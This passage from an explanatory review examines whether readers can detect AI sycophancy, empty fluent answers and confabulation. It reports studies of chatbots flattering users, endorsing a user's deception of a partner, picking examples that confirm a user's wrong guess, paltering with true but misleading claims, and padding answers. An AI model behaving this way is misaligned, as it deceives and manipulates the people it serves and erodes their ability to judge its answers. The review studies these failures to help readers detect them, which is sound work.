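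Afterwards, the participants rated statements such as "The LLM agent appeared to adjust its opinions to match mine". The agent that took the user's side averaged 4.58 out of 7, and the one that stayed balanced averaged 4.01. So people perceived some adjustment when asked about it, but the difference was only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, even though the researchers had made the contrast as stark as they could.

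Participants also rated how authentic the agent seemed, using three statements. One was that the agent "is pretending something just to please its users", so participants who gave a low authenticity score came close to calling the agent sycophantic.

| Agent's tone | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the praising agent seem less authentic, and trust in it fell accordingly. Agreement had the opposite effect with the neutral agent, which people thought more sincere when it told them what they already believed than when it gave them both sides. If that is right, users were suspicious of the wrong behavior whenever the agent left out the compliments. But the evidence is not strong. The difference in agreement's effect between the two agents is only just significant (p = 0.033), and the standard errors suggest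 that neither effect would be convincing on its own.

### Reading someone else's conversation

People are much better at noticing sycophancy as outside observers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) develops a questionnaire for measuring it. The researchers showed each participant one conversation between "A", a user, and "B", a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Participants then rated B on eight statements about uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement.

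On a five-point scale, 291 readers gave the sycophantic chatbot an average of 4.09 and the challenging one 2.70. A second group of 295 gave them 3.94 and 2.92. These gaps are 2.32 and 1.57 standard deviations, which we can read as d'. If we called a chatbot sycophantic whenever a reader scored it above the midpoint between the two averages, we would be right about 88% of the time with the first group and 78% with the second, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

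This is good performance, but the statements about agreement were easy to judge. Readers only had to decide whether B supported A or questioned A's assumptions, which they could do correctly without considering whether A deserved the support. Agreement doesn't seem to have worried them much. Their scores for it were unrelated to how far they trusted the chatbot (correlations of −0.01 and 0.02). Obsequiousness went with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34), and excitement with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25). This fits Sun and Wang's finding that compliments are what arouse suspicion.

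*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* put readers closer to the user's position. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels, from critical to glorifying. They rated six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". Perceived sycophancy rose with the level of validation, most sharply between polite support and strong praise. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became heavy.

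This does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted the approving replies more. Those participants were comparing approval with disapproval, and critical replies also did poorly in the five-level study. A sycophantic reply also need not sound effusive. In one example from Cheng and colleagues' study, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This reply endorses the deception but sounds like a counsellor, so probably few people would see it as flattery.

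Everyday replies also seem milder than the ones readers easily recognize as sycophantic. When the five-level team collected replies to real conflicts from ten recent models, most models averaged low to moderate sycophancy scores, although other models did the scoring. Participants in the main study also read a series of replies at different levels, so they could compare a glorifying reply with a sober one, which ordinary users can rarely do.

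### Whose conversation it is, and what people are asked

Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice for the person receiving it. People who think what they said makes sense find agreement appropriate. This would explain the results, but the studies also differ in method. Some researchers gave people a list of statements about agreement and flattery, which told them what to look for, while others waited to see what people would mention.

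| Study | Whose conversation | How researchers asked | What people perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Their own | Open question about differences | 29% described something like sycophancy |
| Sun and Wang | Their own | Statements to rate | A gap of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations |
| Five-level framework | An imagined user's | Statements to rate | A clear rise from level to level |
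| Rehani and colleagues | A stranger's | Statements to rate | Gaps of 1.6 and 2.3 standard deviations |

The most useful comparison is between Sun and Wang's study and Rehani and colleagues', since both gave people statements to rate. People judging a conversation from outside separated the two kinds of chatbot several times as well as people who had taken part in one. But Sun and Wang compared agreement with balance, whereas Rehani and colleagues compared it with outright challenge, which is much easier to tell apart from agreement. The statements and topics also differed. A clean test would have people rate their own conversations and have strangers rate the same transcripts on the same statements.

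People can also notice sycophancy in their own conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions as one check that its sycophantic and neutral chatbots behaved as intended, and reports that they did. So users can notice agreement when asked about it, but in ordinary use nobody asks them.

Sycophancy can also influence people who are not part of the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments, participants had no personal stake in the dispute, yet the assistant's approval changed their judgement more than it did for people discussing their own conflicts. One likely reason is that people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. An outsider who can identify sycophancy when asked may still be influenced by it when reading for some other purpose.

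Outsiders also have trouble recognizing subtler forms of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues had two trained undergraduates label model replies to personal questions. The two agreed fairly well on whether a reply openly endorsed the user's actions or openly declined to (0.67 after correcting for chance, where 1 is full agreement). When they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutrality, agreement fell to 0.31. A reply might implicitly endorse a plan by helping the user carry it out without commenting on whether it is good. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 conversations using a written rubric, and their agreement was also 0.67. Two of the three had co-written the paper, so readers without that training would probably agree less.

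### Why agreement passes for a correct answer

The difference between insiders and outsiders can arise even if the user isn't vain. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her assistant agrees with everything and an 80% chance that it agrees only with what is true. She makes a claim that she is 95% sure of, and the assistant agrees. From her point of view, an honest assistant would very probably have agreed too, so she has learned almost nothing about which kind she has. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, her suspicion should rise from 20% to only 21%.

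Suppose a friend who gives the claim only a 30% chance of being true reads the same exchange. He thinks an honest assistant would probably have objected, so his suspicion that this one is a sycophant should rise from 20% to 45%. If the same thing happens with ten unrelated claims, the friend should be almost certain that the assistant is a sycophant, while the user should still put the chance at only 29%. They reach different conclusions from the same text, with equally good reasoning, because they started with different beliefs about the claims.

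This also suggests why flattery is easier to notice than plain agreement. A user who is sure of her facts can explain "You're right" by the fact that she is right, but that doesn't explain why the assistant also called her question brilliant. Even to her, the compliment is evidence that the assistant is trying to please her.

The same reasoning can make an honest assistant look faulty. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment believed that a program was not overfitting, or learning its training data too closely. The correcting chatbot rightly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated that chatbot as unreliable because "overfitting may not be the problem". In signal detection terms, this was a false alarm, caused by the same mistaken belief that would have made agreement look sound.

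Agreement may also make people look less hard for problems. Sun and Wang measured irritation together with critical thoughts such as "I found myself looking for flaws in the way information was presented". People whose agent took their side had a lower combined score (2.09) than those with the balanced agent (2.75). Because the score includes annoyance, some of the difference may come from people enjoying agreement. But readers who aren't annoyed also have less reason to recheck an answer.

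An assistant can mislead a user even when every example it gives her is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. She states her guess and her confidence in it, and then an AI agent gives her another sequence. The rule is "even numbers", but a natural first guess is "even numbers going up by two". If the agent picks a sequence to suit that guess, such as 10-12-14, it fits both her guess and the real rule, so she has no false statement to catch.

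She has good reason to become more confident if she takes each sequence to be a random example of the rule. If the numbers run up to 100, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, counting repeats, but only 48 of them go up by two each time. The sequence 10-12-14 is therefore about 2,600 times more likely under her guess than under the real rule. She is wrong to assume that the agent chose the example at random, but she can't discover this from the sequence itself. A sequence such as 18-4-52 would have disproved her guess, but an agent that only confirms her guess will never show her one.

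Conversations about personal matters can work in the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that their approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one. A user may read every sentence carefully, find each one fair, and still not notice that the other person's side is missing. The effect can build up over many exchanges. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled users who become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a validating chatbot. In their model, this can happen even to a user who reasons perfectly.

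Some users notice and don't mind. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some people valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support. Rehani and colleagues cite earlier research in which plainly insincere flattery still won people over. Telling users about the problem may not stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels changed how people saw the chatbot but left them about as sure that they had been in the right.

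## Can readers tell a fluent answer from an informative one?

People often mistake empty text for something deep or thorough, and even professional editors disagree about which texts are worthless. Yet an empty answer ought to be easier to catch than an invented trial or an assistant that is only agreeing with the reader, because she can check whether the reply answers her question. She needs facts from outside the answer to catch the invented trial, and some doubt about her own opinion to notice that the assistant is only agreeing with her.

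### Sentences that mean nothing

The best-known experiments used grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, collected them from two websites that string buzzwords together at random. One of the sites takes its vocabulary from the tweets of the wellness author Deepak Chopra.

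The researchers asked people to think about what each sentence might mean and then rate it from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). In the first study, 279 Canadian students gave an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18% of them averaged below 2, and 27% averaged above 3. The scale slightly exaggerates the problem, because four of its five options rate a sentence as profound to some degree. Later studies added meaningful sentences for comparison.

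| Type of sentence | Example | Third study (114 people) | Fourth study (232 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random buzzwords | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 (including real Chopra tweets) | 2.29 |
| Motivational quotation | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane fact | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 | Not used |

Readers preferred the quotations to the nonsense by 0.4 standard deviations in the third study and 1.1 in the fourth. These figures compare averages over at least ten sentences, so a reader judging a single sentence would do worse. Preferring the quotations is also a debatable measure of good judgment, because a reader who sees nothing deep in the one about the wet person may have high standards.

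People who did well on reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer gave the nonsense lower ratings in every study. They could have been better at spotting it, or they could have rated everything lower, so Pennycook and colleagues also measured the gap between each person's ratings for quotations and for nonsense. In the third study, better reasoners had a somewhat larger gap (a correlation of 0.23). In the fourth, the correlation was 0.10 and not significant, though it was 0.19 among people who didn't know of Chopra. People with fewer paranormal beliefs were also better at telling the two apart, but belief in conspiracies or alternative medicine made no difference. *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and ratings of similar nonsense in 672 people, which is about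 8% of the variation. Because this result also concerns only ratings of nonsense, it doesn't show that people with higher IQs were better at telling nonsense from sense.

Chatbots almost never write sentences like these. A thin reply usually consists of clear, true statements, much like the fact about newborn babies, and readers gave such facts the lowest possible rating 80% of the time. Those ratings don't show that readers would spot padding, because the researchers asked only about profundity. A plain fact can be useful without being deep, and a reader who sees nothing profound in being told that good food and rest support her immune system may still think it answers her question.

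Readers' willingness to assume that a text means something probably does carry over to AI answers. Pennycook and colleagues did not warn participants that the sentences might be meaningless. They suggest that people assume a sentence in a psychology study has a point, and that some blame themselves when they can't find one.

They also recount an older demonstration that is closer to what chatbots do. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a "personal" sketch. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken from an astrology book, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Every student accepted at least eight. The statements were clear, and many were true, but they fitted the other students equally well. A chatbot's reply that "everyone's needs are different"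 may work in the same way, since a user can fill in her own needs and feel that the reply was about her.

### When editors look for slop

Studies of AI "slop", a popular word for low-quality generated content, use more realistic text. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, argue that the word has no sharp boundary, but they count "superficial competence" with little underneath among its typical features. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to make it measurable. They asked 19 specialists, mostly in writing and language technology, to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven faults:

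- low density (many words, little information) and irrelevance
- factual errors and bias, which here includes lacking a point of view where the text needs one
- poor structure (such as repetition), incoherence and unsuitable tone

Slop is therefore broader than empty fluency, which corresponds to the first pair. The specialists mentioned irrelevance most often, in nine of the 19 definitions. In one example from the researchers' guide, a runner wants a faster marathon time, and the reply lists the health benefits of running.

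Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read news articles, some by people and some by models, and short model-written answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text as a whole was slop, then highlighted the bad passages and named the faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so the researchers could compare their judgments.

| Judgement | Measure | Editors 1 and 2 | Editors 1 and 3 | Editors 2 and 3 |
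|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages are bad | Span precision | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Whole text is slop | Kappa | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Whole text is slop | AC1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Low density | Kappa | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Low density | AC1 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Unsuitable tone | Kappa | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Unsuitable tone | AC1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Span precision is the share of one editor's highlighting that another editor also highlighted. By this measure, the editors seem to agree well about which passages are bad. But they agree on whether a whole text is slop about as often as chance would predict.

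Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rate. When a label is rare, both people nearly always say it doesn't apply, so chance agreement is very high and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply.

The first two editors' labels for low density are a good example. Their scores imply that, of the 55 shared texts, both editors marked one, only one editor marked another three, and neither marked the remaining 51. They agreed on 95% of the texts, but chance agreement is 91%, so kappa is only 0.37. With AC1, an alternative better suited to rare labels, chance agreement is 9% and the score is 0.94. Both scores are weak evidence of whether the editors recognise thin text. The four texts that at least one editor marked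 are better evidence, and the editors agreed on only one of those.

The editors called 36% of the texts slop, so its rarity can't explain much of why the kappas for the overall verdict look poor, as Shaib and colleagues suggest it does. Two people who each applied the label at random to 36% of texts would agree on 54% of all texts, and the AC1 scores imply that the editors agreed on roughly 50 to 57%. With 55 shared texts, each kappa could be off by about 0.3 in either direction, so the editors' true agreement could be modest but is unlikely to be good.

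The agreement on passages is also weaker than it looks. Span precision isn't corrected for chance, and the researchers' formula gives a perfect score wherever neither editor highlighted anything. The third editor marked over three times as many passages per article as the second (12.6 versus 3.7), so some of the overlap between them was probably due to chance.

Even so, two editors could agree that a sentence is padding and disagree about whether the article is slop. Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged slop (a correlation of 0.63), and editors may differ in how much bad writing they tolerate. They also seem to have cared about different faults. If they had differed only in tolerance, a strict editor would have called slop everything that a lenient one did, and they would have agreed more often than by chance. In the news articles, the first editor's slop verdicts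 were associated with low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. The second editor's were associated with low density alone, and the third's were not clearly associated with any fault.

The editors labelled low density more consistently (AC1 = 0.55) than tone (AC1 = 0.24). This might be expected, because an editor can check for low density by deleting a sentence and seeing what the text loses, while tone depends on what suits the occasion. The tone category also included wordiness, jargon and unnatural phrasing. Readers looking for signs of AI authorship have similar trouble with style. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), one student listed both "extremely formal" grammar and "errors in grammar" as signs, and the study found that people rely heavily on what seems out of place in a given setting.

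However, much of the gap between density and tone comes from the first two editors, who rarely used the density label and so agreed that it didn't apply. In the two pairs that include the third editor, who used it often, agreement was 0.23 and 0.30 on density, and 0.18 and 0.05 on tone. The editors were also professionals who had a written guide and several rounds of discussion, so untrained readers would probably agree even less.

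### Longer answers, more confidence

Readers who don't examine an answer's content may judge it by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions came from difficult exams and trivia quizzes, and the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

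In an experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. A typical reader would have more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations (d' of about 0.14) and 57% of the time with the briefest (d' of about 0.25), where guessing would give 50%.

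The task was harder than usual because each explanation included a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", which the researchers varied regardless of whether the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59 to 60%. For the models' internal confidence, which readers couldn't see, the figure was much higher, at 75 to 78%.

The long explanations in this study gave reasons, so they weren't empty. It is sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons, provided that good reasons are harder to find for wrong answers. But these models evidently explained their wrong answers almost as convincingly as their right ones, so the extra words didn't help readers who didn't know the subject judge which answers were right. Consistent with this, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of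 explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of padding in a randomised trial. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. For example, they repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections and copied in the paper's abstract. Then 458 researchers with relevant expertise each rated one review, in either its original or padded form.

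The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. On the separate five-point scales, the largest gain was for covering everything a review should cover (0.83). Some of that gain may be defensible, since the padding added words to every section of the form. But the padded reviews also scored 0.31 higher for how well they supported their claims, even though repeating a claim doesn't support it. These evaluators were experts and people wrote the text, so the trial doesn't directly measure how lay readers respond to chatbots. It does suggest that expertise alone doesn't protect a reader against padding. Reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer, also overvalue length and vagueness, according to research that Shaib and colleagues cite.

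### Does easy reading make text seem true?

Psychologists have found that people use "processing fluency", the ease with which they take in information, as a rough guide to truth. In a typical experiment, people are slightly more likely to believe a statement when its colour stands out clearly from the background. Something similar may affect judgements of quality. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred AI-written poems to human ones because they found the AI poems more straightforward and accessible.

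Chatbots write prose that is easy to read whether or not it is informative. If ease of reading makes readers more accepting, it should raise their opinion of informative and empty answers alike. In signal detection terms, it would shift a reader's cut-off for accepting an answer but leave d', their ability to tell the two kinds apart, unchanged. This is still a prediction, because none of the studies above varied how easy a chatbot's answer was to read while keeping its information constant.

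Processing fluency can't be the whole explanation. Readers trusted a 115-word explanation more than a nine-word one, even though it takes more effort to read. Steyvers and colleagues relate this result to older research on persuasion, and suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. The buzzword sentences are also hard to understand. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that vagueness can itself impress people, who may assume that the meaning is too deep to put plainly. So readers might credit an empty text for being clear, long or obscure, and a remedy for one of these may not work for the others.

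### Complaints about "workslop"

Surveys of office workers seem to conflict with this, because many workers say they receive empty AI writing and resent it. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but is unhelpful, low-quality or off the mark. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% believed they had received some in the previous month, and workers estimated that it made up 15% of what they received. It annoyed 54% and confused 38%, and about half thought less of the sender's ability. BetterUp gives the sample size as 1,004 in one place and 1,150 in another.

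These figures measure how people felt about the documents and whether they remember recognizing the problem. Like the hallucination surveys, they can't provide a detection rate, because people can report only what they noticed. Some of the documents that annoyed people may also have been sound. The definition is broad enough to include work that is "just plain wrong". BetterUp sells services to employers, so it has an interest in the problem being large.

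The share of people who admit sending workslop depends on the question. BetterUp reports that 53% accepted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality".

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (19%) described AI as shifting work to the recipient, who had to check claims or cut through unnecessary volume. When senders didn't disclose how they had handled AI output, recipients searched it for signs of human attention and lost trust in the sender if they found none. Recipients in this position are judging whether a colleague took care, and they can draw on what they know about that colleague, whereas a chatbot's user has no such history.

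To measure detection, researchers would have to give ordinary readers informative and padded answers to the same questions and record both hits and false alarms.

### Why readers miss what isn't there

An empty answer contains nothing that clashes with what the reader knows. She may stop at the claim that Napoleon was 7 feet 2, but a missing fact doesn't interrupt her reading. To notice the gap, she has to keep her question in mind and ask what she has learned from the answer.

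Readers can probably tell a fluent answer from an informative one more easily for some questions than for others. "How much vitamin C should I take?" calls for a number, so a reader can see that a reply about general wellness hasn't given one. "How can I sleep better?" doesn't call for a particular kind of answer, so someone who has never heard that caffeine can disturb sleep many hours later won't realise that a reply about calming routines has left it out. Judging whether an answer is empty therefore takes enough knowledge of the subject to have a rough idea of what a good answer could have contained. Sometimes "it depends" is the best answer anyone can give, and text alone may not show whether a vague answer reflects real uncertainty or a lack of effort.

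Readers may also be relying on habits that used to work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about AI-written research, argues that polished writing once suggested that the author had at least spent time on the presentation. Long peer reviews also used to take effort to write, so the evaluators in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues may have been following a rule that was reasonable for unpadded reviews. A chatbot can produce long, polished text with almost no effort, whether or not there is any thought behind it. Readers also can't simply discount AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, finds that people on average don't reliably tell AI-generated content from human work, and that evaluators often rate AI-generated documents as better.

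Many people discover that a text is empty only when they try to use it. Axios quotes the workslop researchers describing confusion on opening such a document, "followed by frustration". A manager who has to set a budget from a memo will notice that it contains no figures, but someone who reads a pleasant reply about staying well in winter, feels reassured and closes the chat may never notice that it contained no useful information.

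## Can readers say which failure they are looking at?

A limited literature search found no study in which ordinary readers sorted AI answers into made-up, sycophantic, empty and sound. The nearest evidence suggests that they would find it hard. When several people judge whether the same answer has one particular defect, they agree only slightly more often than chance. Readers make mistakes, but a single answer also often lacks the evidence needed to distinguish one failure from another.

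### Judging one defect at a time

*Machine Bullshit* reports the closest study, for which Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people in the US through Prolific. They used 30 scenarios in which an AI assistant advises on or promotes something, such as a used car or an investment fund. Each participant read the definition of one defect, then a user's question and the assistant's reply, and said whether the reply had that defect. Ten people judged each combination of reply and defect. The researchers also compared the majority verdict with an AI judge's.

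| Defect | Agreement among readers (alpha) | Replies on which the AI judge matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent but without substance) | 0.18 | 70% |
| Unverified claim (confident but without evidence) | 0.18 | 90% |
| Paltering (true but misleading) | 0.11 | 70% |
| Weasel words (vague and evasive) | 0.03 | 83% |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. If readers say "yes" half the time, an alpha of 0.18 means two of them agree on 59% of replies, compared with 50% by chance.

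That is poor agreement, but readers may still have done better than chance. Suppose half the replies are empty, and each reader independently judges 71% of both kinds correctly. Two such readers would also agree 59% of the time. Their d' would be about 1.1, similar to what readers achieved with made-up facts. The same alpha could come from less accurate readers who share a mistaken idea of what "empty rhetoric" means. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no correct labels to compare the readers' judgments with.

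The figure for weasel words probably understates what readers can do. The results imply that the majority and the AI judge each gave the same verdict to at least 25 of the 30 replies. When verdicts are this lopsided, a few disagreements are enough to bring alpha close to zero, as with the copy-editors' rarely used labels.

Paltering was understandably hard to identify because readers saw only the question and the reply, not the private information that the researchers had given the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The assistant recommends option B as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and mentions option C as a more expensive alternative. The assistant's product data list a HEPA filter for C and no filter type for B, but nobody could learn this from the reply.

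Liang and colleagues then showed 300 other people the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning. Between 89% and 96% of individual responses agreed with the judge, depending on the defect, including 90% for weasel words. People may recognise a defect once someone points it out, or they may accept any verdict that comes with plausible reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's reasoning probably influenced participants. To distinguish between these explanations, the study would have needed another group who saw wrong verdicts with equally good reasoning.

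Even the main study tested something easier than diagnosis, because participants considered one defect with its definition in front of them, whereas a user has to think of the possible defects herself. The researchers also left sycophancy out of the labelling, although their paper counts it as a form of bullshit. Of the four labelled defects, an unverified claim is the closest to confabulation, but an unverified claim can still be true.

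### More labels and better evidence

An older study, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), did ask non-experts to choose among several labels. Paid crowd workers looked for faults in short continuations of news stories, some written by people and others by models up to GPT-3. To take part, workers had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a training task. Ten workers marked each paragraph, highlighting each problem they found and giving it one of ten labels.

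The researchers compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. When a worker labelled words as redundant, at least one other worker had given 88% of them the same label. The figure was also 88% for words labelled as off the topic of the prompt, but only 22% for claims that the worker knew to be factually wrong. A single worker also missed most of what the other nine marked, finding 35% of the redundancy and 3% of the factual errors.

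Redundant and irrelevant text is the closest match here to empty fluency, so this is some evidence that readers can recognise empty fluency more consistently than confabulation. However, GPT-3 and its predecessors repeated themselves and drifted off topic more obviously than current models do. The prompts were also single sentences from news stories, with no user opinion for the model to flatter.

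The labels for factual problems depended on what the worker knew. A worker who recognised a false claim would mark it as a factual error, but an equally careful worker who didn't could mark it "Needs Google", the label for claims a reader would have to look up. "Needs Google" was most common in human-written news, presumably because journalists include a lot of names and figures. The label is useful for finding claims to check, but it doesn't identify which ones a model has made up.

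Detailed instructions seem to help with sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, the annotators' rubric asked three questions:

- Did the user express or imply a view, preference or self-image?
- Did the reply move towards it?
- Did that make the reply less sound, for instance by dropping a necessary caveat?

A reply counted as sycophantic only if it met all three conditions. In one example, a user says that an academic adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other says that the adviser is probably too cautious and that little revision is needed. Both replies are friendly, but only the second meets all three conditions.

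The annotators' agreement of 0.67 is far above the lay readers' 0.18 for empty rhetoric. But two of the paper's authors were among the annotators, and the researchers had written all 48 conversations themselves, 14 of them as clear cases of sycophancy. The set also contained six factual errors in reply to users who had expressed no view, so the annotators had to separate some ordinary mistakes from sycophancy. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had expressed a view. The rubric counts leading questions and implied assumptions as views, which leaves a lot to judgement.

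Annotators who have the correct answers agree with each other much more. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to separate hallucinations from other errors, such as wrong answers given with visible hesitation. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models. Annotators in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* reached 0.59 on the simpler question of whether a reply in a real conversation contained a hallucination. The tasks differ in other ways, so the answer key may not explain the whole gap.

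Reviewers can also agree that something is wrong but disagree about what it is. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares an AI judge with human annotators on records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. The reported figures imply that both found a hallucination in about 142 records but disagreed about its type or location in 32 of them. Agreement on the type was at least 0.595 when the evidence was in one place, and at most 0.211 when they had to connect several steps. A reader who has only one chatbot answer may not see all the steps.

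### Misleading clues

Without better evidence, readers may judge by tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead them. In the study, a model rewrote Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. The rewrites were meant to be more "receptive", meaning that they acknowledged the other person's point of view, and 97.9% of them kept the original verdict.

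The comments nevertheless scored much higher for sycophancy on four existing indicators: validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. Most of the increase consisted of false alarms, since the comments still told the person they were wrong.

These were researchers' scoring methods, and the study doesn't show that lay readers make the same mistake. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive ones. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the gain was only 0.13 for replies written by models, which were already fairly courteous. Isley and colleagues didn't ask whether participants found either reply sycophantic. But someone who treats compliments and sympathy as signs of sycophancy would probably make similar errors, and would also miss a model that agrees in a dry tone.

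Readers' opinions of one quality can also affect their opinions of another. In the questionnaire studies by Rehani and colleagues, people who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to rate its information as worse (correlations of −0.27 and −0.33), while those who saw more uncritical agreement tended to find it more empathetic (0.34 in both studies). This suggests that people may rate information lower partly because they dislike the flattery, though some of the low ratings may be accurate, since flattering replies can contain worse advice.

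One of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues complained that ChatGPT would give one answer about dental care, cars or current events and then reverse itself the next time, and concluded that it was built to agree with users. That diagnosis could be right if the user's own opinion had changed or had come across differently. But if the user had only asked again, we would expect such reversals from confabulation. Some of the engineering students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey made the opposite mistake and described overly agreeable answers as hallucinations.

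### Three comparisons

These mix-ups are understandable because whether an answer shows one of these failures depends partly on what the model would have written in other circumstances. The clearest evidence comes from changing those circumstances and comparing the answers.

A user can look for confabulation by asking the same question again, which is the idea behind Farquhar and colleagues' test, but a single repeat may not be enough. If a model places an invented trial in Norway in 80% of its answers, a user who has seen that version and asks three more times has only a 49% chance of seeing another country at least once. A change also shows only that the detail is unstable, so the user still has to find out which version, if any, is true.

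One way to test for sycophancy is to ask the same question as someone with the opposite view, since a sycophantic answer should move towards whoever is asking. Isley and colleagues used a version of this test, presenting each dispute once from the user's point of view and once neutrally, in the third person. Their score is the share of disputes in which the model blames the user more in the neutral version, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no overall deference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although their replies differed considerably in how receptive they sounded. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Tone was therefore a poor guide to deference, though the two can rise together. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56.

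A model can change its answer in response to a user's opinion without being sycophantic, because the opinion can be evidence. If someone who lives in a country says that a gesture is rude there, the model has good reason to consider that. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares three versions of a question: one with no opinion, one with a third party's opinion and one with the same opinion from the user.

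Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that the gesture is rude when the prompt gives no opinion, 68% when an unnamed person calls it rude, and 80% when the user does. The first 8 points could be a reasonable response to evidence, and the other 12 come from the opinion being the user's. Those 12 points may understate sycophancy, because mentioning only one outside opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

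A reader can test for empty fluency by imagining the answer under a different question. An empty answer will often fit just as well. Because this test doesn't require asking the model anything, emptiness should be the easiest of the three failures to diagnose from text alone. But "I don't know" and "it depends" also fit almost any question, and either can be the best answer available.

### The vitamin C replies again

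The user in the earlier example was sure that vitamin C prevents colds and asked how much to take. The table shows what we would expect if we ran the three comparisons on the four replies.

| Reply | Ask again | Ask as someone who doubts vitamin C | Put another question above it |
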